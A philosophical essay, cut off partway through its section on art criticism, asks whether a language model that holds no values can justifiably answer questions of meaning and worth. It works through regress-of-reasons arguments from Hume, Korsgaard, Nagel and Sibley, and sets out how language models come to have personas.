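# Can a system that holds no values answer questions of meaning and worth?

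## The question and the argument behind it

Some questions cannot be answered without judging one thing better, worse or more worthwhile than another. These value-laden questions include whether someone lived a good life and which of two readings of a text is better. People have long put such questions to priests, critics, judges and friends, and they now also put them to large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The programs reply fluently, but there is an argument that no such reply can be a justified answer, because reasons for a judgement of value have to end in something that someone values, and a program values nothing.

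### Three questions and two kinds of meaning

A retired engineer might ask whether her career was worth it. She could list the facts: twenty-two bridges, a decent pension, and many evenings when she got home after the children were asleep. Checking every item wouldn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much the bridges count against the evenings.

One question of worth is whether a poem is good. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen told Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that models would write poems worth 8.8 out of 10 within a few years but perhaps never a 10. He worried that developers grade a model's work with rubrics, or lists of criteria, and that the best poems may have something that no rubric covers. Whether or not he is right, a rubric contains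 somebody's opinion about what poems should do, so grading by rubric still depends on a value judgement, made when the rubric was written.

The last example, whether fitting a trampoline into the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, looks like a question about a word. Both sides in a US appeal argued over the word's ordinary meaning, according to the judicial opinion reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), though the court ruled on what the insured had put in his application, as Colorado Lawyer (2026) notes. Ordinary usage is enough to settle that planting a hedge is landscaping and rewiring a kitchen isn't. But it may well not settle the trampoline case, and whoever decides must then choose the better reading, for example by closeness to everyday speech or by fairness to the policyholder. This involves a smaller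 value judgement than the other two examples do, but even a lawyer who insists that everyday speech alone should decide is making one.

"Meaning" covers two easily confused things in these examples. The meaning of the word "landscaping" is the activity it names, while the meaning of a career is its significance. A poem has both kinds of meaning, since a reader can ask how to interpret the third line and whether the poem is worth reading. In *First-person experience, artificial intelligence and the symbol grounding problem*, the philosopher Diana Gasparyan (2017) similarly distinguishes reference, which connects a sign to something outside the system of signs, from the sense that an action has for the one who does it. Engineers might connect the word "stone" with stones by fitting a computer with a camera, but on her view that would leave open whether anything had a sense for the machine.

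### The argument in steps

Suppose the engineer decides that her career was worth it, and a friend asks why. She says that the bridges were safe. The friend asks why that matters, and she says that people got home across them. If the friend keeps asking, she eventually replies that she just cares about people getting home, repeats herself, or changes the subject. Philosophers call this series a regress of justification, because the friend can ask for a reason behind each answer. Maastricht University's *Why God's Favorite Color is Blue*, a report of a talk by the legal theorist Jaap Hage, opens with a child questioning her father in this way. He says that the sky is blue because of the ocean, the ocean because of the water, and the water because God made it so, and that God made it so because he likes blue. Such chains tend to reach somebody's liking something, as this one does, but the child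 then starts to ask why God likes blue.

Most links in a chain like this are instrumental. A thing has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, as a safe bridge is good for getting home. It has final value when it is good for its own sake. Final value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value, which *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes as value that depends on a thing's internal properties. But someone may treasure a letter from a dead friend for its own sake because of who wrote it, and that is not an internal property of the letter. Final value is what matters for the regress, because the question is whether the reasons go on to something further.

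The argument then runs as follows.

1. A justified answer to a value-laden question needs a stopping point, a reason at which the chain of reasons ends.
2. A stopping point needs someone who values something.
3. The system values nothing.
4. So the system cannot answer the question.

Gasparyan comes close to this in print. She considers whether biological usefulness could end the chain of why-questions, and rejects it because one can always ask why survival is good. Practical usefulness in general also fails, since what is useful is useful for something else. She argues that the chain ends with affect, a felt desire or emotion that the person who has it grasps without inference. We can't help believing that some felt states are preferable to others. She gives the example of a chess computer that holds every possible move and combination. Hardly any human could beat it, yet a human had to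 specify which colour it plays and that winning is the aim. A win for White and a win for Black are equivalent for the machine, and it could not begin without somebody's wish.

The chess example supports a weaker conclusion than Gasparyan draws from it. It shows that the program's aim came from a programmer, but the program still acts on that aim, and the example leaves open whether an aim that came from outside can be the system's own. Gasparyan also goes further than step 2, which requires only someone who values, by requiring someone who *feels*.

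The numbered version also has a gap, because the "someone" in step 2 need not be the one who answers. If the engineer cares about people getting home, her caring might end the chain, and a model would only have to find it and reason from it. To reach its conclusion, the argument has to add that whoever answers must also do the valuing. Altman's reply to Cowen relies on the same gap. He argued that even if nobody at OpenAI can write a poem that rates a 10, people can recognise one, and whatever process humanity uses to decide which poems are 10s could supply a signal to an AI. Cowen answered that the process is collective, a bit mysterious and bound up with history. Altman granted that it changes from one generation to the next but thought it could still serve.

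A critic of the argument can deny any of the first three steps, or accept the conclusion and say that the output is useful anyway. Denying step 1 means holding that a justification doesn't need a last reason. Perhaps reasons support one another in a web, or perhaps it is enough to be able to answer each doubt that somebody actually raises. Denying step 2 or step 3 requires some background, first about value and then about the machines.

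### What a value judgement might be

Realism about value is the most direct way to deny that a chain of reasons needs a valuer in order to stop. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), which argues against realism, defines it as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. If realism is right, a chain of reasons could end in a fact, such as that suffering is bad, whether or not whoever cited the fact cared about it. A system without values could then report such facts the way a reference book does.

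That would not make the system reliable. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* raises a separate difficulty about truths concerning what to do or to value. A model can work from the truths it has towards those it lacks when truths fit together consistently. Insofar as truths about value conflict and do not form a system, this method works less well, and people have to do more of the deliberating. This difficulty does not depend on whether the model cares about anything, so it would remain even if step 3 were refuted.

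Sentimentalists, unlike realists, think feelings are basic to moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) gives the example of a French handyman who spends a day fitting a neighbour's skylight for free, while the neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any. Readers feel something against the neighbour and judge that he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists disagree about how the feeling and the judgement are connected. Some hold that moral facts themselves involve human responses. A machine with no feelings could still get such facts right, much as a colour-blind person with a good instrument can sort red paint from green. Others hold that suitable feelings play a central part in justifying the judgement, which would support most of the argument. The encyclopedia treats the two claims as logically independent, so someone can accept that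 value depends on feeling and still reject step 4.

According to expressivism, a sentence like "the poem is good" is a conventional device for expressing an attitude for or against something. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains the idea by contrasting two ways to show dislike. A person can say that they dislike something, which is a report and may be false, or they can boo. Expressivists think moral sentences work more like the boo, and most of them now extend the account to value judgements generally. On this account, if a program with no attitudes printed "the poem is good", the sentence would keep its conventional meaning, but the program would lack the attitude that sincere use requires. The program could still correctly report that most critics admire the poem, though someone who asked whether the poem is good might feel that this answered a different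 question.

### How a language model comes to talk like someone

To judge whether step 3 is true, we need to know what "the system" is and roughly how developers make it. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In the first phase, pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through it (books, news, code, forum threads) and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They do this because accurate prediction requires much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network cannot continue well without something that functions like multiplication. The paper also shows a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write the next lines plausibly,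 the network needs some model of what David wants. Training therefore pushes the network from the start towards representing values, that is, towards carrying usable information about what people favour.

This phase produces a base model, which can continue a sermon or a rant, depending on which it is given. Developers then turn it into an assistant. A good prompt is enough to make a rough one. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that began with fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, which made further helpful behavior the most likely continuation. For the finished product, developers adjust the parameters again, a step they call post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning guided by human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the model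 should behave.

A trained assistant has a steady character, or persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. A speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, but their values should stay the same. Under a hypothesis discussed in the paper, post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contained, including some that nobody intended.

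Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character. They think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's goals and values, as it is with a fictional character's, but much riskier to talk that way about the network. They are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is even roughly right, "the system values nothing" is ambiguous, because "the system" could mean the network or the Assistant. The Assistant might have values that the network lacks, just as a miser in a novel can love money when the novelist doesn't.

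### No values, borrowed values, unfelt values

People who say that AI has no values often mean one of three things: that nothing in the system plays the role of a value, that the only values in it are those of its makers or users, or that it has values but no feelings to go with them. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) discusses all three in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, and his definitions make it possible to tell them apart.

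He defines values as systematic preferences, criteria by which one option consistently beats another. He accepts that a language model plainly has values by that definition, but denies that it has *inherent* values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and evolution has equipped it to tell what helps from what harms. If a data centre loses power, the program in it stops and does nothing to get the power back. He argues that the model acquires its preferences from human text and from training for usefulness, and that its goals come from whoever writes the prompt. It also lacks what psychologists call valence, the experience of a situation as good or bad for oneself.

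Step 3 follows directly only from the claim that nothing in the system plays the role of a value. Heylighen's remarks about where values come from don't establish it, since the engineer got her values from parents, teachers and a long evolutionary history, and nobody concludes that she has none. His remarks about feeling support it only if valuing something requires feeling something about it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

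Survey evidence also counts against the flat denial. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared some 150,000 model queries with data on 95,000 human ones, using the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Repeating a question produced widely varying answers from the same model, so the researchers treated its values as a distribution. Even so, the more advanced models converged on a concentrated, rather idealised core, so their answers follow a pattern that isn't arbitrary. But a questionnaire records stated preferences, and a system that could predict how a decent, well-educated respondent would fill in the form might produce the same pattern. The result is therefore compatible with the view that models represent values without holding them.

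Another defence of the conclusion appeals to social practice rather than to anything inside the machine. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), to make a claim is to take on a commitment within a social practice, where others keep track of what one has said and can hold one to account for it. People can assess a model's outputs within that practice, but the model itself takes on no commitment. On this account, people within the practice confer the standing to answer, so no discovery about a model's values or feelings would settle whether it has that standing. The account also changes the meaning of "answer" in step 4 from giving good reasons to standing behind them, which is different because a text can contain good reasons that nobody stands behind.

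The last reply accepts the conclusion but still uses the system's output. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, recommends something similar, although his reason is that no objective test could show a machine to be good at such judgements. He thinks it is reasonable to use AI to explore a decision such as which career to choose, but an abdication of responsibility to let it influence the part that no evidence can settle. The engineer could have a model list what she gained and gave up, then weigh these herself. But Prewitt concedes that facts and values overlap, and a model that lists the missed evenings first and the bridges last has already affected how she weighs them.

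## How chains of reasons for acting come to an end

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume used an example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his second *Enquiry*, to show that reasons for acting run out. A man says that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness hurts. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he has no reason to give. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure.

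Hume concluded that the chain must end, because we can't want everything for the sake of something else, and that it ends in "sentiment", meaning feeling. A chain could end in something other than feeling, so he needed further arguments for the second conclusion. He compares a young tree that outgrows and kills its parent with the emperor Nero, who murdered his mother. The relations between killer and parent are the same, yet nobody calls the tree a criminal, so he thinks the crime must come from how people feel about it. This argument is a little hasty, since Nero knew what he was doing and a tree knows nothing. His point about usefulness is harder to reject. To call a thing useful is to say that it tends towards some end, and if we didn't care about the end, we wouldn't care about the means either.

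### Going on for ever, or round in a circle

A chain of reasons can go on forever, return to something already in it, or stop. Hume dismissed the endless chain in one sentence. Klein (2007), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, complains that theorists of knowledge have dismissed endless chains of reasons for belief just as quickly. Laurence BonJour, for example, thought the finiteness of human minds was enough to rule them out.

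An endless chain of *means* does look hopeless. If exercise is good only for health, health only for work, work only for money, and so on forever, each item has worth only because of the next, and nothing in the chain has worth of its own. But the links needn't all be means. In *Normativity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) starts by remarking that what you should do depends on your goals and beliefs. It also depends on how you handle doubts about your goals and which decision theory you use. Whenever someone declares the list complete, there can be reasonable doubt about how to use what is on it. He would therefore keep analysing "should" at every level, without treating any level as final.

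He grants that the series does stop in practice, because a person's values and beliefs are in their neurons and they act on what is there. His infinite series consists of questions that a person *could* raise, and nobody has to answer them all before acting. This makes it more plausible than infinitely many reasons in one person's head. But it also means that people act on something they haven't justified, and Hume was asking what that something is.

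A small circle of reasons is useless. A man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy so that he can exercise has given no reason to start. But large circles, in which dozens of values support one another, have serious defenders.

### "And what then?"

Questions about the meaning of a life can form the same kind of chain. In *A Confession*, the novelist Leo Tolstoy describes asking them when he was nearly fifty, famous, healthy and happily married. While busy with his estate, he would think that he was going to have 6,000 desyatinas of land (some 16,000 acres) and 300 horses, "and what then?" He asked what his son's education was for. He imagined being more famous than Shakespeare and couldn't see what would come of that either. He turned to the sciences and found exact answers to questions about light and chemical compounds, but no answer to whether his life had any meaning that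 death would not destroy.

It isn't obvious what had gone wrong for Tolstoy. He writes that if a fairy had offered to grant his wishes, he would not have known what to ask for, which sounds as if he had stopped wanting things. But he also complains that he had no wish whose fulfilment he could consider *reasonable*. Something like a wish still came to him now and then, and he dismissed it as a leftover habit. If he really wanted nothing, then on Hume's view his chains of reasons had nowhere to end. Or he may still have wanted things but demanded a reason for every want, a standard that no chain of reasons could meet on Hume's view.

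The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that meaning also produces a regress. As Chang and Pitassi (2020) explain in *The Relational Account of Meaning in Life*, he held that a thing's meaning depends on how it connects with what lies outside it. The retired engineer's career might get its meaning from her bridges, and the bridges from the towns they join, but then someone can ask what gives the towns meaning. Nozick thought the series can end at anything with intrinsic value, because we don't have to look beyond a thing to find that value.

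Thaddeus Metz, who also writes on meaning in life, objects that people can add meaning to their lives without connecting to anything outside, for example by overcoming an addiction. Chang and Pitassi think he has a stronger objection, which is that if meaning just is what results from connecting with value, the word "meaning" adds little to talk of value. This may weaken Nozick's theory, but it helps here because it turns the question of where meaning comes from into the question of what has value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most analytic philosophers take meaning in life to be good for its own sake anyway. Nozick described the greatest kind of meaning as "unlimited", according to the same entry, so there is presumably nothing wider from which to doubt it.

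In "The Absurd", Thomas Nagel denies that chains of reasons need to reach so far. Nobody needs a further justification for taking an aspirin for a headache, or for stopping a child from touching a hot stove. These chains end within life, whether or not life as a whole has a point. A larger purpose wouldn't help much, because anyone who can ask "and what then?" about 300 horses can ask it about the glory of God or the progress of humanity. If it is all right to stop asking there, it was already all right to stop at the headache. Nagel still thinks life is absurd, because people can doubt everything they take seriously while continuing to take it seriously.

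This seems a good answer to Tolstoy's worry about death, which assumed that a chain of reasons must continue into the future and so must break when he dies. But Nagel's examples show only where some chains end, not why the headache is a proper place to end. The reason might be that the sufferer dislikes it, that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, or that no sane person asks for a further reason.

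### What the probabilities leave out

Decision theory gives the gap between facts and choices an exact form. The theory that Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. U(o) measures how strongly the agent favours o, and the sum is over all outcomes.

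Suppose three engineers each get an offer to run a bridge project far from home, and they agree on all the facts. An engineer who accepts will have few evenings with family, and there is a 0.7 chance that the bridge gets built and a 0.3 chance that the client cancels it. An engineer who declines will build no bridge, and has a 0.8 chance of evenings at home and a 0.2 chance of losing them to overtime.

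| | U(bridge, few evenings) | U(evenings, no bridge) | U(neither) | EU(accept) | EU(decline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ana should accept and Ben should decline. Cleo gets no guidance, and changing the probabilities would not help her. If U(o) is the same number c for every outcome, then EU(a) = c × Σ P(o | a), and since the probabilities add up to 1, every act has expected utility c. Her position is like Tolstoy's when he wrote that if a fairy had offered to grant his wishes, he would not have known what to ask for.

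More research wouldn't lead Ana and Ben to agree either, unless it changed what they care about. If two acts differ in their probabilities, at least one outcome is likelier under one act than under the other. Someone who gives that outcome a utility of 1 and everything else 0 will prefer the act that makes it likelier. Someone who gives it −1 instead will prefer the other act. So probabilities alone, however complete, can't rank the acts.

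The utilities have to come from somewhere, but the formula works the same way whatever their source. Hubin's version takes them from the agent's own preferences. A realist might insist that bridges and evenings have a true worth and enter that in the table instead. Ana's brother could copy out her numbers, do the sum and correctly tell her to accept, even though he would hate the job himself.

### Desire

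The simplest proposal is that a chain ends when it reaches something the person wants. Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, illustrates a modern version with an example of Mark Schroeder's. Ronnie likes dancing, so the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go, because it helps explain why going would promote something he desires. A man who hates dancing can know the same fact and have no such reason.

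Critics object that desires can pass reasons along but can't create them. If Ronnie has no reason to want to dance, they ask, how can he have a reason to go where the dancing is? Hubin reports this objection and answers that it misunderstands the purpose of this kind of theory. On one reading, he means that the theory is for working out what follows from people's ends, not for justifying those ends. Hubin's title describes the norm as groundless but still a norm. That seems right about Ronnie, but it is less comfortable when the desire is cruel, because a torturer who wants to hurt people then has a reason to buy pliers.

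The other standing complaint is that desires are too easy to obey. If what a person wants most is simply whatever she does, she cannot go against her desires. Hubin illustrates this with the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that the sun obeys him but checks an almanac before planning to order a sunset for about twenty to eight. Hubin agrees that this is an objection to the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that preferring something just is choosing it or being disposed to choose it, but he rejects that doctrine.

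His example is a man at a spa who pays a dollar for the Jacuzzi, a dollar for the sauna, a dollar for the pool and then another dollar to get back into the Jacuzzi. Outwardly he resembles the textbook fool who keeps paying to swap possessions until he has the one he started with. The two differ in what they want, which their behaviour alone doesn't reveal. So a desire that can end a chain of reasons has to be more than a pattern in someone's behaviour.

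If chains end in desire, step 2 of the argument against machines is true, because a chain can stop only where someone values something. In the case of the engineer's career, that person is the engineer, and an adviser would need only to know her desires. Hume is stricter about moral judgement, since he thinks that to blame someone is to feel something. Yet he defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval, and he says that which actions have this effect is a plain matter of fact. A being with no sentiments could presumably investigate which actions do.

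### Facts that need no further reason

A realist would say that Hume's man stopped in the right place but misdescribed it, because the badness of pain is the reason he hates it, not a result of his hating it. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, mentions knowledge as another possible stopping point, since it may be valuable in itself and therefore rational to seek.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, has the best-developed objection to this. Stern quotes her charge that the realist stops the regress "by fiat". She argues that he sees he needs an answer after which nobody can ask why, and so declares that he has one. In Tanyi's version of her challenge, a person who hears of such a fact can still ask, "Why should I care about these facts?"

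Korsgaard's main example is the principle that we have a reason to take the means to our ends. Suppose a realist cites this as a fact and a listener asks why she should care. The realist might reply that she already has the general end of taking the means to her ends, and that following the principle serves it. But this gives her a reason only if she has a reason to do what serves her ends, which is what she was asking about. Tanyi distinguishes two readings of her question. On the first, the fact leaves her unmoved, and psychology may offer several ways to supply a motive. On the second, which he takes to be the real challenge, the fact does move her, but she sees no reason to go along with being moved.

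He also shows that it applies more widely than Korsgaard intended. The same question arises for a desire theory that treats reasons as natural facts about what would satisfy people's desires, because Ronnie can ask why he should care that the party would satisfy one of his. A realist may well find this reassuring, since the question is not a special problem for his theory if it counts against every theory. He can also say that someone who asks for a reason to care about her reasons has already heard them, and that any new reason would only raise the same question.

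If some chains do end in facts about value, step 2 is false for those chains, and an answerer would need only to detect the facts. That may be hard to do. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, summarises Korsgaard's worry by remarking that there are no Geiger counters for goodness. If human beings detect goodness by feeling, a machine without feelings would have to rely on their reports, and it would have trouble telling which of them were mistaken.

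### The one who chooses

Korsgaard wants the chain of reasons to end at a point where asking "why" again makes no sense, and she looks for that point in the person asking. Stern finds two arguments in her work.

1. To act, rather than be pushed around by impulses, you must take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can do that only if the impulse fits some way in which you identify yourself, such as being a father or a Quaker. She calls this a practical identity.
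3. You can't adopt any particular identity without also adopting the identity of a human being, meaning a reflective animal that needs reasons.
4. You can't adopt that identity without valuing your humanity.
5. So if you act at all, you must value your humanity.

The regress arises at step 3. A man buys a toy because it will make his daughter happy, and this gives him a reason because he is her father. If asked why he lives by that identity, he can't answer that it leads him to do good things like buying toys, because toys matter in this way only to someone who already lives by it. If he cites his being a husband, he can be asked why he lives by that identity too. His identity as a creature who reflects on who he is seems different, since he would have to reflect in order to doubt it.

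Stern thinks the argument fails at this step. Someone might urge a loving son to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time on his sick mother. The son knows that with another upbringing he might not have been loving, but this gives him no reason to doubt his identity as a loving son. The considerations in favour of trading would move him only after he had stopped being one. His chain of reasons can end with that identity, without continuing to humanity in general.

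The other argument starts from a single choice, which Kahn illustrates with a piece of chocolate. When I choose to eat it, I treat eating it as good, but it is good only because I want it. Wanting it isn't enough, because a man with gout may want red meat even though it is bad for him. The chocolate must also contribute to my happiness. My happiness is good only if I deserve it, and I deserve it only if I have a good will. Korsgaard identifies a good will with the power of rational choice, properly used. So when I treat eating the chocolate as good, I also treat my own power to choose as good without any further condition.

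Stern thinks this argument has a better chance of succeeding, provided realism is rejected. He notes that Satan could use its simple form to prove the value of his devilish nature, and he prefers a version in which people value themselves specifically as rational agents. Ridge (2005) is more critical in *Why Must We Treat Humanity With Respect?*, pointing out that someone who rejects realism need not say that things are good *because* we choose them. Someone who thinks that value judgements express attitudes can say that we choose things because they are good, and mean by this that she favours choosing them whatever people prefer.

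He also thinks the argument undermines itself. It starts from the claim that nothing has value apart from rational choice, yet concludes that rational agency has value unconditionally. Some proofs of God's existence similarly start from the premise that everything has a cause and end with something that has none. Korsgaard has since said that we confer value on ourselves too. Ridge replies that our value would then still depend on a condition, though one that always holds. This looks like the most damaging objection, because her regress was supposed to end in something with unconditional value.

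A chain can end this way only if a rational agent values its own agency, so step 2 is true on Korsgaard's view. Her view also comes closer than the others to requiring that the *answerer* be the valuer. Stern quotes her as saying that value is directly accessible only from inside a reflective point of view, and that an outside observer can say only that people find themselves valuable. An adviser outside every such point of view could describe the engineer's reasons but could not endorse them. A machine that did step back from its impulses and ask whether to act on them would be different, because its own chain of reasons would have an end.

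Her later work changes the requirement. Kahn reports that she now traces value to creatures for whom things can go well or badly, including animals that cannot reason about what they do. On this version, a clever system with nothing at stake could fail the requirement even though a hen meets it. Kahn doubts that this extension to animals succeeds, because people may value their animal side only as part of a rational being.

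### Values that hold one another up

All three of these endings assume that something must stop the regress, but some philosophers reject that assumption. In *Foundationalism and the Metaphysics of Practical Reasons*, White traces it to the fear that there are no reasons for acting at all unless some reason can stop the regress. He argues that this fear has led theorists to look for a special kind of thing that counts as a reason by its nature.

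A want that nobody reasoned their way into is an excellent candidate for a last reason, but it loses much of its appeal without the assumption that there has to be one. On the alternative view, a reason needs backing when somebody actually doubts it, and the backing can come from whatever isn't in doubt at the time. The engineer defends the long hours by pointing to the bridges, and the bridges by pointing to the people who cross them. If someone doubts that strangers matter so much, she can point to how she felt when a stranger pulled her son out of a river. On another day she might defend that feeling by pointing to something she took for granted this time. A commenter on abramdemski's essay compares people to Neurath's ship, which the sailors rebuild plank by plank while it is at sea.

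The trouble with relying on coherence alone is that too many sets of preferences are coherent. Ana's and Ben's are both consistent, and so are those of a well-organised fanatic. In his replies to comments, abramdemski adds that people who rely on coherence alone usually fix in advance what counts as coherent, for instance by the rules of probability, and that this is a foundation too. He would let people revise the standard of coherence along with everything else. A commenter objects that a system able to revise anything would be constrained only by physics. Abramdemski answers that a programmable computer has fixed hardware and yet has very few limits on what it can run. This shows that a system can be flexible even if part of its structure is fixed, but not that its revisions will be for the better.

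If values form a web, step 1 fails, because no single reason is the last one. Something like step 2 may survive, because the web has to start from something, usually what people already care about. Answering a question of worth would then mean considering many values at once and adjusting them to one another. That takes a lot of information and judgement, but it isn't clear that it requires caring about any of those values.

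### The turned spade

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks how anyone could justify following a rule in one way rather than another. A person who runs out of justifications has reached what Wittgenstein calls bedrock, and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." Applied to reasons for acting, the idea is that a chain of reasons ends where the people who share a practice stop asking for more. A boy who asks why he should keep a promise might be told that breaking it would damage trust and leave his friend waiting in the rain. If he understands this and still asks why a promise should count for anything, he probably hasn't learned yet what a promise is.

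Tanyi discusses Peter Railton's related idea that much of what people do on purpose is automatic. On this view, people trust their senses, memory and desires by default, and because this trust involves no judgement, no demand for justification arises. Drawing on T. M. Scanlon, Tanyi objects that standing judgements about what counts as a good reason lie behind such habits, and that people can be asked to justify these judgements. This may happen only in times of great distress. Tolstoy was in great distress at fifty, and telling him that landowners simply do buy horses would not have helped.

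A more serious objection is that a practice can be morally bad. As a young man, Tolstoy challenged men to duels and sentenced peasants to punishment, and he writes that his contemporaries thought him comparatively moral. In Paris he watched an execution and decided that it was bad even if everyone since the creation of the world had thought it necessary. He judged by his own heart, which sounds more like Hume than Wittgenstein. A defender of practices can reply that Tolstoy had learned his horror of killing from other people and was using one part of what they had taught him to condemn another. Perhaps he was, but the practice doesn't settle which part should take priority.

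When a chain of reasons ends in a practice, an answerer must know that practice. A foreign diplomat can learn when to bow and correctly advise a newcomer, even if the custom bores her. The practice exists because enough people care to keep it up, but she doesn't have to be one of them to give correct advice.

Chains of reasons need not all end in the same way. Whether the engineer should have taken the distant job may depend on what she wanted, while the reason not to sign off an unsafe bridge may be that people would die and that this is bad, whatever she wanted. Step 2 holds for chains that end in a desire or in a chooser's regard for her own agency, but fails for any that end in a fact about value. If a chain ends in a web of values or a shared practice, somebody has to care about something, but that person need not be the one answering the question. To cover every value-laden question,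 the argument would also need to show that none of these chains ends in a fact about value.

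## Why reasons in art do not add up to a verdict

Ana's brother could copy out her utilities, do the sum and correctly tell her to take the bridge job, but there is no such sum for a painting she loves. She might tell him that it has pale colours, a curving outline and two figures in the foreground, and he might believe all of it and still have no idea whether the painting is any good. Several philosophers think more detail wouldn't help him, because reasons in art must ultimately rest on somebody's own experience of the work. If they are right, the argument against machines is more likely to succeed for poems and paintings than it was for careers.

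### No list makes a thing graceful

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes and ears can confirm that a picture has kneeling figures or that a play takes place in one day. It takes taste to say that the picture lacks balance or that a line is graceful, and by taste he means an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. He agrees that the second group depends on the first, since a vase may be delicate because of its curves and pastel glaze. But he argues that no list of such features guarantees that a vase is delicate.

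We can't establish that something is delicate by applying a definition or by adding up its features. A square, by contrast, is defined by its four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but being good at chess counts only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough abilities of that sort are sufficient. Slimness and pale colour typically go with delicacy, but they go equally well with being insipid or washed out. Similarly, a regular metre can give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

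Sibley allows some exceptions. A description can rule out a quality, since a painting that consists of a few very pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. A description may even be enough to show that a thing has a quality. A face with one red, rheumy eye, the other eye missing, a warty nose and a greenish pallor is presumably hideous. He thinks such cases are rare.

He then imagines a man who knows that he has no taste and wants to hide it. The man studies what people call delicate, works out some rules and often says the right thing, though he has "not seen, but guessed". A slight change in the vase could upset his calculations, and people could fool him with a false example and a made-up explanation. He would have no more reason to choose tasteful things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

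I think a language model is only partly like this man. He relies on rules that he can state, and a neural network isn't limited to those. Sibley denies that the difficulty is merely one of complexity, because the same pale patch can make one picture succeed and spoil another. This shows that features don't add up one at a time, but it doesn't rule out that a system sensitive to whole combinations of them could judge the effect of small changes as well as a person of taste does. If it could, "guessed" would be the wrong word. The remark about the deaf man would still apply, since sorting vases reliably gives the sorter no reason to want a delicate one.

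### A critic's reason as a direction

Ten years earlier, the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg had reached a similar conclusion about verdicts. His example was a critic who praises El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* and mentions a wavelike contour in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) sets out the argument the critic would have to be making if the contour were a premise.

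1. Artworks with this contour are better for having it.
2. This painting has it.
3. So this painting is better for having it.

Nobody believes the first line, and Isenberg thought the same would be true for any other feature. He concluded that the critic is giving "directions for perceiving". By using the word "wavelike", the critic directs the viewer to look for something other than a colour or a straight line, and the viewer then either sees it or doesn't.

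Defenders of principles have tried to repair the first line. Stephen Davies restricts it to particular types of work, such as Italian Renaissance paintings or Hollywood Westerns, and John Bender weakens it to a tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Davies hasn't shown that his restriction removes every counterexample. Bender's version can survive counterexamples, but it supports only the conclusion that a painting is "probably good", and a critic who said that would sound as if she hadn't seen it. To learn either kind of principle, critics would first have to find some works good without it.

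The entry adds that a principle can be no sounder than the observations behind it. That seems too strong, since the average of a hundred rough measurements can be more accurate than nearly all of them. Inference may therefore be a decent way to predict verdicts, even if people couldn't have reached their first verdicts that way.

A work's qualities also do not settle its overall merit. According to the encyclopedia, Sibley argued in a later paper that "good because comical" makes sense in a way that "good because yellow" does not. But a comic scene can ruin a tragedy, so someone still has to judge whether it does in a particular play.

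### Asking why about a Poussin

Nicolas Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake* (1648) shows a corpse and a snake in a dark corner, and a brightly lit woman on a path. In *Aesthetic Communication*, Page (2025) uses the art historian T. J. Clark's account of the painting to show how critics explain what is distinctive about a work. Suppose a critic who agrees with Clark tells a friend that the painting is great, and the friend keeps asking why.

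| The friend asks | The critic answers | Where this leads |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it great? | It has an unusual kind of balance. | To a quality that takes taste to see |
| Why call it balanced, with a corpse in the corner? | The woman's lit figure makes room for the darkness there. | Back to the canvas |
| Why doesn't she simply distract from the corpse? | The picture asks how much death nature can contain and still be something people value. | To an interpretation, then back to the canvas |
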